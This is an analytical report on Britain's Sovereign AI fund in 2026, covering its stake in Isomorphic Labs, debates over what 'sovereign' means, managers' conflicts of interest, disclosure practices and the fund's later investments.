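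Companies House, the official register, listed only two directors in November 2025, both in post since the company was formed. One was an American lawyer whose address was Alphabet's headquarters in California, and the other was an Irish business executive based in Dublin. Hassabis was not a director, and nobody had joined the board in the eight months since Thrive's investment. Thrive may have gained some influence through a shareholders' agreement, which the company would not have to publish.

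Alphabet's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*) includes Isomorphic in "Other Bets", the group's businesses outside Google. Alphabet describes these as independent companies, some of which have their own boards and outside investors. This probably gives Hassabis a lot of freedom in running Isomorphic, but Alphabet still has its power as a shareholder.

Alphabet almost certainly still owned most of the company after the Series B. If outsiders had provided all $600 million of the 2025 round at a post-money valuation of $2 billion, an invented figure chosen to be low, they would have bought 30% and left Alphabet with 70%. If they had then provided all $2.1 billion of the Series B at $10 billion, the lowest of the outside estimates, Alphabet's holding would have been diluted by 21%, to about 55%. Alphabet actually put money into both rounds, so its share was probably higher, although any shares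 issued to staff would reduce it.

Alphabet's later accounts do not settle the matter, because they give only totals for all its subsidiaries. In the first half of 2026, outsiders' interests in those subsidiaries rose from $3.4 billion to $7.1 billion, and Alphabet received about $3.8 billion from selling such interests (Alphabet, 2026). This is more than the whole Series B, so at least $1.6 billion must have come from other subsidiaries.

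Much of Isomorphic's registered intellectual property appears to belong to the British company. IPQwery, an index of patents and trademarks, lists 21 patent records and 38 trademark records under the company's name. IsoDDE's models and training data are probably worth more, but no public register records who owns them. As the controlling shareholder, Alphabet has strong influence over whether the company sells or licenses any of this property.

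Isomorphic will owe British corporation tax on any profit it makes in Britain. The rest will belong to the shareholders in proportion to their holdings, so most of it will belong to Alphabet. Some profit may arise outside Britain, for example if the company licenses its technology to an overseas affiliate that sells the medicines.

### How many of the fund's companies were American

In July 2026 Tom Darling reported in the New Statesman article *Who owns the future?* that more than a third of the companies the fund had backed were US-owned. His organisation, The New Contract, had obtained the information through freedom of information requests. Darling also reported that the government had attached no conditions to these investments.

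The article does not give the exact count, but it was probably four out of nine. Narayan had told Parliament in June that the fund had announced three share purchases and six offers of computing time. If the FOI responses covered those nine companies, three would have been exactly a third, and five would have been more than half.

Darling does not name the four companies. Isomorphic was very likely one of them, because Alphabet's control of it is public record. Since the fund had bought shares in only three companies, at least one of the four must have received only computing time.

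The count also depends on the definition of "US-owned", which the article does not give. Startups that hope to attract American investors often create a parent company in Delaware. If a startup's British founders own 70% of a Delaware parent, which owns all of their London company, the London company is American by its immediate owner but British by the majority of its ultimate owners. The fund had offered to pay the legal costs of moving such parents to Britain, so it evidently expected to encounter some. Such a startup is very different from Isomorphic, whose controlling owner is one of the largest companies in the world.

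### The critics' case

Darling mainly worries that Britain depends on technology that other governments can cut off. He points out that the American government had recently placed export controls on Anthropic, which briefly withdrew its most capable models from users worldwide. He thinks a fund meant to reduce this dependence should leave the state able to stop the companies it backs from moving abroad or selling themselves to a large American firm.

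Another objection based on the finding is that British taxpayers are enriching foreign owners. Whether that is true depends on the kind of support. If a company is worth £90 million and the fund pays a fair price of £10 million for new shares, the company is then worth £100 million. The fund owns 10%, worth £10 million, and the existing owners' shares are still worth £90 million. The investment itself has not enriched them, although they may benefit if the extra money helps the company grow.

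Free computing time is different because a company's owners give up no shares in return. The fund values its maximum allocation at £4.7 million, and an award of that size could raise a company's value by about as much. If Americans own 80% of the company, they gain up to £3.8 million. The objection is therefore stronger for the companies that received free computing time than for Isomorphic, whose deal came with no announced allocation.

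The critics have good reason to say that a small shareholding gives the government little power to stop a sale. Alphabet can sell its own shares in Isomorphic unless it has agreed otherwise. Venture-backed companies also commonly have "drag-along" rules, which let a specified majority of shareholders force the rest to sell on the same terms. If Isomorphic has such a rule, the government could have to sell its shares even if it objected.

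A move abroad might not require a shareholder vote. The directors could open the next laboratory in Massachusetts and recruit the next hundred scientists there. Isomorphic would still be a British company with a London address, but after several years most of its important work could be done elsewhere.

Darling also wants the government to expand public computing, support open-source software and set strict public-interest conditions for companies that use publicly owned data, energy or land. He wants public bodies to buy more from British suppliers. He says Amazon and Microsoft control up to 80% of the British cloud market. The competition regulator reports that Britain is overcharged by at least £500 million a year because of restrictive licensing, a sum equal to Sovereign AI's original budget.

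These proposals would reduce the public sector's dependence on American software more than a stake in Isomorphic would, but they would not give Britain a drug-design company of the same quality. Darling accepts that no medium-sized economy can be independent of both the United States and China, and he wants Britain to work with other democracies. The government also thinks self-sufficiency is impossible, so the two sides disagree mainly about what the public should get in return for its support.

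### The government's case

The government never promised that the fund would back only British-owned companies. Two weeks before the Isomorphic deal, in the speech *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, Kendall (2026) defined sovereignty as reducing excessive dependence and becoming more resilient in areas of national priority. She rejected the idea that it meant going it alone, and argued that Britain should become "an indispensable partner" in the world's technology industry because this would give it leverage.

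The International Trade Administration summarises the British position as "about leverage, not control", and adds that Britain acknowledges it cannot have its own technology industry without American companies. The idea is that Britain can bargain for what it needs from other countries if they need something from Britain. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a policy brief from the Bennett School at Cambridge, similarly aims for Britain to remain able to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it.

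Kant, the fund's head of ventures, has called the technologies that countries want to control "the most globally interdependent object that humanity might have ever created" (quoted in FII Institute, *The Future of AI Is Built, Not Owned*, 2026). Brookings (2026), an American think tank, similarly argues that no country can separate itself entirely from the research, supply chains and data that AI depends on.

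There is also an economic argument, independent of leverage, that Britain keeps many of the jobs, taxes and skills whoever owns the shares, as with DeepMind. A British owner with less money than Alphabet might also have employed fewer scientists. When Kant explained the investment, she stressed that Isomorphic was "being built in Britain" and did not mention who owned it.

A strict ownership rule would be awkward to apply. If the fund backed a British-owned startup that later raised most of its money from American investors, the fund might have to sell its shares just as the company became successful. The rule could also discourage the company from accepting the money it needed to grow. The fund's strategy names two foreign-owned companies as standout British successes: DeepMind, owned by Google, and the chip designer Arm, mostly owned by the Japanese company SoftBank.

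This is a good reply to anyone who wants the fund to avoid American-owned companies altogether. But most of the benefits come from Isomorphic's presence in London, which predates the public investment. The government would have to show that its shares made the company more likely to stay or grow there.

The argument about leverage is also incomplete, because Britain has leverage only if it can grant or refuse something that others want, and a very small shareholder in Isomorphic can refuse almost nothing. Ministers could have avoided some of the later criticism by claiming less. Kendall promised "greater control and greater leverage" in her speech, and the fund's strategy said that Britain should have the "strategic control" to turn its AI companies into global leaders.

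### What could keep a company in Britain

The fund relies mostly on making companies want to stay in Britain. Sovereign AI describes early investment and its other support as a way of "building the roots" that keep companies in the country. In a House of Lords debate on 1 June, one peer asked what the government would do to keep companies headquartered in Britain once they needed to expand. The minister replied that Britain should be the best place to "start, to scale and to stay". She mentioned public computing, procurement and AI growth zones (areas the government has chosen for data centres). None of these incentives would oblige a company to remain.

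Shortly before the launch, Narayan (2026) had made a stronger claim in a letter to the MP Chi Onwurah, writing that the fund would invest in potential global winners, "ensuring they have a stake in Britain". If Darling is right that the investments carried no conditions, the fund could encourage this but not ensure it.

There was a commercial reason to leave conditions out. Suppose an American buyer offers £500 million for a company and the best British offer is £400 million. If the fund owns 5% and can block the American sale, doing so costs the fund £5 million and the other shareholders £95 million. Other investors will foresee this risk and may pay less for their shares or ask the founders to refuse the public money. The best companies can most easily refuse it.

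The most direct way to obtain such a power is a golden share, which lets a government veto particular decisions however small its financial stake. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government obtained a golden share that lets it block moves such as transferring the headquarters or jobs abroad. Britain has long held special shares in the defence manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. Both governments were able to demand these shares because the United States could have stopped the steel deal and Britain owned the two manufacturers before privatising them. Sovereign AI had no comparable bargaining power over Isomorphic, which could easily have completed its round without the fund.

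The fund could instead ask for a covenant, a contractual promise such as keeping the company's headquarters and half of its researchers in Britain for five years. When SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, it made binding commitments to keep Arm's headquarters in Cambridge and double its British staff within five years. Arm still has its headquarters in Cambridge, but it listed its shares in New York in 2023. Covenants can therefore protect specific things for a limited time, as long as the government knows in advance what it wants to protect. They would suit the fund best when it leads a startup's funding round and can negotiate the terms.

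A repayment clause lets a company leave if it pays. Israel's innovation agency uses one for research grants. A company that transfers the resulting know-how abroad may have to repay up to six times the grant, plus interest. If Sovereign AI applied the same multiple to £10 million of support, a departing company would owe £60 million. That could change a small startup's plans, but it is less than 4% of what Isomorphic raised in its Series B. A repayment clause seems particularly reasonable for free computing time, because the public receives no shares in return.

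The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives ministers much more power than any of the fund's shareholdings do. Ministers can examine acquisitions that may threaten national security, then block them or impose conditions. Buyers must notify the government before certain deals in sensitive industries, usually when their holding passes 25%. Ministers can also examine some purchases of assets such as intellectual property.

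A sale can need clearance under the Act even when the company's directors support it. In July 2026 the American investment firm Arlington Capital Partners offered £345.6 million for Gooch & Housego, a British maker of optical components for aerospace and defence. The directors recommended the offer, but it could not go ahead without clearance, according to *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6* by informationmatters.

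These powers apply whether or not the government owns shares, so the Isomorphic investment did not add to them. They also do little to stop a company from gradually moving abroad, because hiring scientists in another country is not an acquisition. Ministers can intervene only for reasons of national security, and the loss of well-paid jobs would not normally qualify.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

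Much of the dispute arises because people use "sovereignty" to refer to several different aims. If it means ownership, Isomorphic does not qualify, because Alphabet controls it and the British government's holding in May was probably well below 1%. The government's stake is better than none, but no plausible investment from a £500 million fund could have made the company British-owned.

Isomorphic has a much stronger claim to be sovereign if sovereignty means location. Its headquarters are in London, and its intellectual property includes patents registered to a British company. R&D World reported that the company was managing 17 drug programmes and planned to recruit at its American and Swiss sites as well as in London. The best evidence that the investment had helped would be a decision to put a new laboratory or team in Britain that might otherwise have gone abroad.

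In a crisis, a company based in London can still depend on decisions made in the United States. If IsoDDE relies on Alphabet's computers, for instance, an American restriction on Alphabet could interrupt work in London. PoliticsHome asked whether American technology companies could act independently of their government in such a case, and one interviewee, Darlington, said "it's not clear".

Britain would still have some power over Isomorphic's medicines. Under the Patents Act 1977, the government can authorise others to supply a patented drug for public services without the owner's consent, as long as it pays compensation. It can do this whether or not it holds shares in the company. This could be useful in a pandemic if the drug already existed and another manufacturer could make it. Neither this power nor the public shareholding would give the government access to IsoDDE to design a new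 drug.

Finally, sovereignty can mean a share of the profits. The government now has one, but Britain would probably gain far more through tax. If Isomorphic eventually made a taxable profit of £100 million in Britain, it would owe £25 million at the main corporation tax rate of 25%. If it paid out the remaining £75 million as dividends, a 0.1% shareholding would bring the government £75,000. The tax bill could be much lower, because companies can deduct earlier losses and pay a reduced rate on profits from patents. Even at the reduced rate of 10%, the Treasury would receive more than 100 times as much from tax as from its shares.

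## Conflicts of interest and disclosure, May to December 2026

The government wanted experienced venture investors to run Sovereign AI, and most of them have money in startups. Travers Smith argues that a fund's success depends on its team's judgement and experience, and thinks the government chose well in making James Wise chair. The correlation of 0.1 that Kerr and his co-authors found suggests that experience does little to help investors predict which startups will succeed, but experience probably helps them meet founders early and negotiate terms. Someone who has been a venture investor in Britain for ten years is likely to have a financial interest in some of the companies that approach the fund.

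That interest often takes the form of carried interest, a share of a venture fund's profits that goes to its managers. Suppose a fund pays £5 million for shares in a startup and later sells them for £25 million. If the managers are entitled to 20% of the £20 million profit, they share £4 million, and a partner with a tenth of that gets £400,000. A partner who leaves the firm usually keeps some of this entitlement.

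A manager who moves to a public fund could therefore profit from the fund's decisions. Public money can help a company grow, and other investors may treat the government's backing as a sign of quality. The manager could also benefit if the fund turned down one of the company's competitors.

### Suzanne Ashman's appointment

Suzanne Ashman became managing partner of Sovereign AI in May 2026 after a decade at the venture funds LocalGlobe and Latitude (Sovereign AI, 2026). LocalGlobe was an early investor in CuspAI, which uses AI to find new materials, and in the chip designer Olix. Sovereign AI later bought shares in both companies.

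On 13 May the Green MP Siân Berry asked how the government had assessed Ashman's potential conflicts, "including her previous roles in venture capital and her personal connections". Ashman is married to Euan Blair, the eldest son of former prime minister Tony Blair. While she worked at LocalGlobe, it invested in Euan Blair's training company, Multiverse, according to *Revealed* (Williamson, 2026), an article for the British news outlet the Nerve.

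Narayan replied that Ashman stood aside from any decision that might involve a real or perceived conflict. She had agreed the details with DSIT's permanent secretary, the department's most senior official. Narayan used the same text to answer three other questions from Berry about the appointment. He did not name any company or explain how officials would identify a conflict.

Sovereign AI's *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026) repeats the commitment to stand aside but lists no interests. The page is dated May 2026, but the campaign group The Citizens said that the fund did not publish it until October. The group did not allege wrongdoing.

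Ashman's interests became public in December because of an official's mistake. In October the Nerve had made an FOI request about Ashman's investments in AI companies. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which had taken over the fund, refused, saying that answering would exceed the £600 limit for government departments, equivalent to 24 hours of staff time at £25 an hour. But it accidentally attached Ashman's conflict-of-interest statement, dated 10 November, to the refusal. It later asked the Nerve to delete the documents. A complete search might have exceeded the limit, but the department already had a document that answered much of the question.

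According to Williamson, Ashman has carried interest in 17 investment vehicles set up by her former employers. He used company filings to link three of them to CuspAI and Olix. He also reports that she invested her own money in a third startup that Sovereign AI supports.

Ashman had declared these interests to the department, and the rules allowed her to keep them if she stood aside, so holding them does not show that she broke any rule. When Sovereign AI announced its investment in CuspAI, it quoted Joséphine Kant, the head of ventures. This is consistent with Ashman having taken no part, but does not prove it.

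Standing aside works well when a manager has one or two conflicts, but 17 vehicles could hold shares in many startups. If Ashman stands aside only when one of those startups applies, she can still decide whether to fund its competitors. If she also stands aside for the competitors, the fund loses its managing partner's judgement on more of its decisions. Either way, the decision may fall to colleagues who work for her and know that she could profit. Someone from outside the fund could chair those decisions instead.

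### How the government treated earlier appointees

DSIT had been stricter with Ian Hogarth, a venture capitalist who in June 2023 became chair of the taskforce that grew into the AI Security Institute. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* lists four of his investments that fell directly within the taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold his shares in the first three at a price calculated for the date he took the job, so he gained nothing from later events. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged not to profit personally from them.

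DSIT's permanent secretary at first told Baroness Stowell, a member of the House of Lords, that the agreement with Hogarth was commercially sensitive, and gave her only a summary. The department later published the names of the companies and the main terms, so it could presumably do the same for Ashman.

Carried interest is usually harder to sell than shares. But under an arrangement like the one for Stability AI, Ashman would keep her entitlements and give up any gain made after her appointment on companies the fund might back. This would remove most of the financial conflict. It could also cost her far more than a civil service salary, and might deter other good candidates.

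The government's dealings with Matt Clifford, whose plan led to the fund, give critics another reason to distrust private assurances. DSIT at first refused to publish a full list of his investments. Democracy for Sale later obtained the list through an FOI request and reported on it in *Revealed*. Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded, had stakes in 449 technology companies, and he held dozens of other investments in his own name.

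In September 2026 Clifford took a lobbying job at Anthropic. He planned to remain chair of ARIA, the public research funder, while standing aside from ARIA's business with Anthropic. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called this "a clear conflict of interest", and he resigned from ARIA within days. The Business and Trade Committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026) asks ministers to publish their assessment of the conflict and the safeguards they had agreed. It does not mention Sovereign AI, but the fund also relies on safeguards agreed in private.

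### James Wise and Balderton

Ashman left her firm to join the fund, but ITPro reported at the fund's launch that Wise would remain a partner at Balderton. The government had announced his appointment in a letter of 20 November 2025 (UK Parliament, 2025). London Tech Week's profile of Wise describes his focus at Balderton as AI, energy and health, which overlaps with the fund's priorities. He also led the firm's investment in Prior Labs, an AI company that the German software group SAP bought in May 2026, according to Sifted's *James Wise on why the Sovereign AI Unit criticism is wrong*.

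A current partner's conflict of interest differs from a former partner's. As chair, Wise could learn which startups need money or are making good use of public supercomputers, and that information would be valuable to Balderton. Balderton might also want to invest in the same companies as the fund, or already own shares in them.

Hogarth also kept his job at Plural, a venture firm. His published terms barred him from sharing confidential information with outside interests, and he agreed to stay out of Plural's decisions about companies covered by the institute's work. The government does not appear to have published similar terms for Wise. He may have agreed to some privately, but outsiders cannot assess them.

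### Whether any of these interests involve Isomorphic

No published declaration shows that Ashman or Wise holds an interest in Isomorphic. This is weak evidence that they have none, because Ashman's declaration lists no interests at all and Wise does not appear to have a published declaration. Isomorphic's announcements of its 2025 round and its Series B are better evidence, because they do not name LocalGlobe, Latitude or Balderton among the investors.

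Ashman probably had little or no part in the first investment. Berry was still calling her appointment "proposed" the day after the government announced the Isomorphic deal. Wise had been chair for almost six months by then.

EMEA Finance's *The UK government bets big on AI* notes that Kant, who spoke for the fund when it announced the deal, used to work at Google, Isomorphic's sister company. A former job is not a financial interest, and there is no evidence that she still owns Alphabet shares. A public register of the senior team's interests would settle such questions.

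ARIA has a declared link to Isomorphic through Max Jaderberg. Its register for January 2026 lists him as a non-executive director and gives his position as Isomorphic's president (ARIA, 2026). ARIA worked with the Sovereign AI Unit on the Encode fellowship, but it has no formal role in the fund's share purchases.

### What the government withholds

The government has not disclosed the size or terms of its investment in Isomorphic, or of some of the fund's other investments. When Callosum announced a $100 million seed round in August, press reports described the fund's contribution as "significant", but nobody published the amount, according to *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026). Startups often keep a funding round secret for months, so a fund may have to withhold a company's name until the founders are ready to announce the round.

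There are good commercial reasons for some of this secrecy. If the government revealed, for example, that £10 million had bought 0.1% of Isomorphic, anyone could calculate that the company was valued at £10 billion. Isomorphic might not want its next investors to know that. The fund could also lose bargaining power if founders knew what terms it had given others.

But these are mainly reasons to withhold the share price. The sum invested does not reveal the valuation unless the percentage stake is also public. Publishing the sum could still cause some harm, for example if other investors took a small investment as a sign of doubt. The government could also disclose whether Isomorphic had promised to keep any staff or research in Britain without revealing anything about the share price.

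Taxpayers cannot tell even roughly how much the fund invested, and the amount could change the assessment of the whole deal. An investment of £1 million would be mostly symbolic, whereas £50 million, well above the usual range, would mean the fund had put a tenth of its original budget into a company that had little trouble raising money.

The Freedom of Information Act lets a department withhold information if releasing it would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Anyone refused information can ask for an internal review, complain to the Information Commissioner and then appeal to a tribunal. The case for secrecy usually weakens with time, especially once a later funding round has set a new share price, so the fund could publish the amount of each investment after a year or two with much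 less risk.

### What other public investors disclose

The British Business Bank is more open. Its *Future Fund Portfolio Overview*, updated every quarter, names the 645 companies in which the pandemic fund holds shares, gives the region of each and counts the insolvencies. The Bank also publishes totals for the companies it backs directly. By June 2026 it had invested more than £600 million in more than 50 of them (Bacudo, 2026, *British Business Bank boosts late-stage UK scale-up funding*), an average of about £12 million each.

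The Bank also often discloses how much it puts into private venture funds. For example, it supplied £75 million of the first £175 million raised for Molten Ventures' growth fund (Didymus, 2026, *Molten Ventures lands £75m British Business Bank anchor for £350m-targeting growth fund*). But it does not always publish what it pays for shares in a single company, and did not do so for Ineffable Intelligence.

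Temasek, the Singaporean state investor that also joined Isomorphic's Series B, publishes an annual review of its portfolio's total value, its returns over periods of up to several decades and its percentage stakes in major companies. It does not routinely publish what it pays for small stakes in private companies, and its contribution to the Isomorphic round is also unknown. Sovereign AI's silence about a single deal is therefore fairly normal. But it could publish regular totals, as both investors do, without revealing any company's share price.

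### When the public could learn more

Ministers can keep declining to answer MPs' questions about the investment on the grounds that the information is commercially sensitive. But select committees can question officials in person and may agree to take sensitive evidence in private. The Business and Trade Committee scrutinises the department now responsible for the fund.

According to DSIT's accountability statement, the permanent secretary is personally accountable to Parliament for whether the department spends public money properly and gets value for it. The National Audit Office (NAO) audits the department's accounts and can also investigate value for money. Its auditors could examine the Isomorphic papers, including the price and the reasons for investing, but might leave confidential figures out of their report. A full study could also take years. The NAO published its study of the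 British Business Bank in 2020, more than five years after the Bank began operating.

Routine accounts will come sooner but probably contain less detail. The accounts DSIT (2026) published in July cover the year to 31 March, which ended six weeks before the government announced the Isomorphic investment. Their table of public bodies has a single line for British Technology Investments, the company that buys the fund's shares, showing net income of £24 million and no employees. They also show £60 million of planned capital spending for 2026–27 under a heading for shareholdings by the department's public bodies. This may include Sovereign AI's purchases, but nobody could work out the Isomorphic stake from it.

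British Technology Investments must file its own accounts at Companies House within nine months of its financial year-end, 31 March. Even a clear total for its shareholdings would be hard to interpret, because the company does not invest only for Sovereign AI. The government page *British Technology Investments Ltd* says it invests through NSSIF, the older national security fund.

| Document | Likely date | What it could reveal |
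|---|---|---|
| British Technology Investments accounts to March 2026 | By 31 December 2026 | Possibly a note about share purchases after the year ended |
| Isomorphic's annual list of shareholders | Early 2027 | The number of shares the government owns |
| Departmental accounts to March 2027 | Probably summer 2027 | Total spending and gains or losses |
| British Technology Investments accounts to March 2027 | By 31 December 2027 | The combined value of its holdings, including its Isomorphic shares |

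Isomorphic's own filings may reveal the most. A British company must tell Companies House within a month of issuing shares how many it issued and how much the buyers paid. If these filings and the annual list of shareholders showed that British Technology Investments had bought 20,000 shares at £500 each, anyone could calculate that the government had paid £10 million. This would work only if the government bought its shares directly from the British company and holds them in the name of British Technology Investments.

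## The fund under a new government, July to December 2026

In July 2026, three months after DSIT launched Sovereign AI, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the department and divided its work among three others. Science and innovation went to the Department for Business and Trade, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service went to the culture department. AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser.

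The UK government did not say in its fact sheet on these changes which department would run the fund. In practice, two departments seem to share responsibility for it. BIST handles FOI requests about the fund, and the Cabinet Office usually takes the lead in announcing the fund's investments.

Kanishka Narayan, who had answered MPs' questions about the fund as a junior minister, became AI minister and now attends cabinet, where he can make the case for the fund to senior ministers. He has since spoken for the government on the fund's investments, its purchases of British AI chips and a new laboratory for AI and biosecurity. He does not head either department. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, runs BIST.

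### The case for abolishing DSIT and the objection to it

The government argued that technology underpins the whole economy rather than being a separate sector, so responsibility for it should sit with the departments that can use it. BIST would support innovative companies from basic research through to expansion, and have closer links to the British Business Bank and the National Wealth Fund, another state-owned investor. Closer links to the Bank make some sense for Sovereign AI, because the Bank can keep financing companies that have outgrown the fund. But the Bank and Sovereign AI did not need a reorganisation to cooperate, since they had already invested together in Ineffable Intelligence in April.

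BIST also gained the Investment Security Unit, which examines takeovers under the National Security and Investment Act. The department responsible for the fund's shares would therefore examine a foreign bid for a company in which the fund had invested. As a result, officials might hear about a worrying sale earlier. However, the department would have a financial interest in letting a profitable sale go ahead. That interest would be small if the fund's stakes are as small as its usual range suggests.

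In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop calls the change a mistake. She argues that DSIT, which Rishi Sunak created in 2023, had brought related policies together and had just recovered from the disruption of being set up. Reorganising departments can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including lost productivity, a sum comparable to Sovereign AI's entire budget. She also points out that the AI minister now has to work across two departments, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Moving AI policy to the Cabinet Office may not help public services adopt AI, since the Government Digital Service struggled to modernise them when it was based there.

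The reorganisation did not visibly slow the fund's investments. The fund announced one eight days after the government published the changes, and at least three more in November. Deals like these need a small team and money that ministers have already approved. Dunlop's objection applies more to the fund's promises of faster visas, health data and government contracts. All three depend on help from other parts of government, which a fund with two parent departments may find harder to get.

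### The October Budget

John Healey, the new chancellor, presented his first Budget on 28 October. It included more than £700 million for AI, according to *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), and Healey argued that AI showed the need for an active state more clearly than anything else. Most of the money was for protection against AI's dangers, including £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £165 million for a programme on biological threats.

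Sovereign AI received an additional £60 million, a 12% increase on its original £500 million. HM Treasury said in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published four days before the Budget, that the money would help the fund invest directly in promising companies.

On 23 November, however, the government put the extra money at £140 million (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence*, 2026). It has not explained the difference from the Treasury's £60 million. The higher figure probably includes other Budget measures, though this is a guess. *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget* (Ingham, 2026) lists a further £60 million for Sovereign AI's procurement scheme and £18 million for a new academy of chip design, which would bring the total to £138 million, or about £140 million.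 The Treasury's figure is the safer one for the money available to buy shares, because the Treasury linked it specifically to direct investment.

It is also unclear how much of the procurement money is new. HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) had already announced the scheme's first competitions in August. The £60 million in the Budget could raise the total to £160 million or pay for part of the £100 million already promised.

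HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) describes borrowing costs across the G7, a group of large rich economies, as at or near their highest for decades. This makes the fund's financial task harder, because its portfolio is supposed to earn more than the government pays to borrow. If the government borrows £10 million to invest for ten years, the investment has to grow to about £16.3 million to break even at an interest rate of 5% a year, compared with £14.8 million at 4%.

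Healey also gave the fund a new area to invest in, physical and industrial AI, which covers robotics, autonomous systems and advanced manufacturing. In these fields, AI models control machines or help run factories. Companies often need to build equipment and test it in the real world, which is slower and more expensive than testing software, so a £10 million investment will probably pay for less. But a British company may find customers nearby, and any factories it builds in Britain could employ people who are not AI researchers.

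The addition filled a gap in the fund's original priorities, which did not include self-driving vehicles or robots even though Kendall had launched the fund at Wayve, a company she called "the global leader in embodied AI for autonomous driving".

### The investments after Isomorphic

By the end of November the fund had bought shares in at least six more companies. The table covers five of them and leaves out Augur, another startup the fund backed, because there are no confirmed figures for it.

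| Company | Announced | Field | Round | Valuation | Other investors named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuspAI | July | Design of new materials | Series B, $450 million | – | – |
| OLIX | 30 July | AI chips | "Nine-figure" sum | Over $1 billion | – |
| Potential Sciences | 5 November | Chemistry simulation for drug design | Seed, "eight-figure" sum | – | Twin Path Ventures, Odyssey, Nauta Capital and others |
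| Fractile | 11 November | AI chips | Series C, over £500 million | Over £5 billion | British Business Bank, CapitalG, Lightspeed, Redpoint |
| Agon | 23 November | Testing of military AI | Series A, $70 million | $450 million | NSSIF, Northzone, Lakestar, XYZ, Lux Capital |

Most of these rounds were large, but the fund did not disclose how much it put into any of them. Its typical range was still £1–10 million in November, according to Wraight (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund and NSSIF make first joint deal*.

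At $1.33 to the pound, an investment of £10 million would have been about 0.6% of Isomorphic's Series B. It would have been less than 2% of Fractile's round and about 3% of CuspAI's. A nine-figure round raises at least 100 million, so the same investment would have been at most 13% of the money OLIX raised. These three companies had little trouble attracting private investors. OLIX had raised $220 million earlier in the year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI invests in UK startup reinventing AI chips* (2026). (The venture firm where Suzanne Ashman used to work was an early investor in both OLIX and CuspAI.)

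The Isomorphic deal was therefore an extreme example of a type that became common. The Fractile deal is the closest match. Fractile was valued at over £5 billion, so £10 million would have bought less than 0.2% of the company, a similar share to what it would have bought of Isomorphic at the lowest outside estimate of its value in May. CapitalG, one of Alphabet's investment funds, joined both companies' funding rounds.

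Agon and Potential Sciences were different. An investment of £10 million would have been 19% of Agon's $70 million round and bought about 3% of the company. Even so, the round was more than four times the top of the usual range for a Series A, and Agon already had private backers. The state may have helped it more as a likely customer than as a source of money. Tristam Constant, the company's chief executive and a former army officer, called the decision by Sovereign AI and NSSIF to make Agon their first joint investment "a strong endorsement".

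Potential Sciences best fits the fund's original purpose. It was raising its first large sum, and the fund offered money and time on public supercomputers. Most AI models for drug design learn from laboratory measurements, which are slow and expensive to collect. Potential Sciences instead uses the laws of quantum physics to calculate how molecules behave, then trains its models on the results. Hatem Helal, the company's founder, says in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026) that more efficient software lets a seed round pay for work that used to require a dedicated data centre.

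The fund now owns shares in companies that may compete with each other. OLIX and Fractile both design AI chips, and Potential Sciences could become a rival to Isomorphic or supply it with useful data. Owning potential competitors makes sense for a venture investor that expects many of its companies to fail. It is harder to reconcile with Matt Clifford's original proposal for concentrated bets on national champions, because two British companies in the same field may split the available engineers and customers.

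### How the official reasons changed

When the fund invested in Isomorphic in May, Liz Kendall spoke about faster drug discovery and hope for patients. In November ministers emphasised industry and security. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) presented the Fractile investment as a way to depend less on "fragile overseas supply chains". Reynolds said Fractile was helping to carry out the government's plans for reindustrialisation. Twelve days later, when the fund invested in Agon, the government called national security its first responsibility.

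Much of this difference comes from the companies. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield" where developers can test military AI against simulated drone attacks or disrupted communications, so ministers were bound to talk about defence. Potential Sciences is a fairer comparison with Isomorphic because both work on drug design. Narayan said Potential Sciences could help "unleash the next great wave of medical discovery", and the science minister, Chris McDonald, hoped for medical breakthroughs. Kendall could have said the same in May, and the main addition was a statement that the fund was "driving the modern reindustrialisation of Britain".

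The UK government had also cited resilience before Burnham took office. In June, its *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) gave resilience and long-term economic security as reasons to support British chip companies. A June update to the government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* presented Sovereign AI as part of the response to "changing geopolitical realities". The phrase "home soil", which the government used for both Fractile and Agon in November, had appeared in April in City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs ‘British winners’*.

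The change was therefore mostly in emphasis, but the fund's portfolio moved in the same direction. Its first three investments were in software for AI chips, general AI research and drug design. Between July and November it added two chip designers and a defence company. An independent committee normally chooses the companies, so ministers may not have asked for these deals, but they can still influence the portfolio by adding sectors and providing money.

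The new reasons require different evidence of success. The fund can use rising share prices and new jobs as evidence of growth, but evidence of resilience would be that Britain is better able to obtain something important during a crisis. A British chip design helps only partly, because most of the world's most advanced chips are made in Taiwan. An investment in Isomorphic is also harder to justify as a way to build resilience, because the shares give the government no claim on the company's drugs in a pandemic.

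Ministers also made a doubtful claim about economic growth when they announced the OLIX deal. They said that the global market for AI chips should reach $1 trillion in the early 2030s, and that a 5% share would bring Britain $50 billion. But in December the government gave $1 trillion as the forecast for the entire semiconductor industry, which includes the chips in cars, phones and washing machines. If AI chips made up half of that market, a 5% share would be worth $25 billion rather than $50 billion, and no British company is close to either figure.

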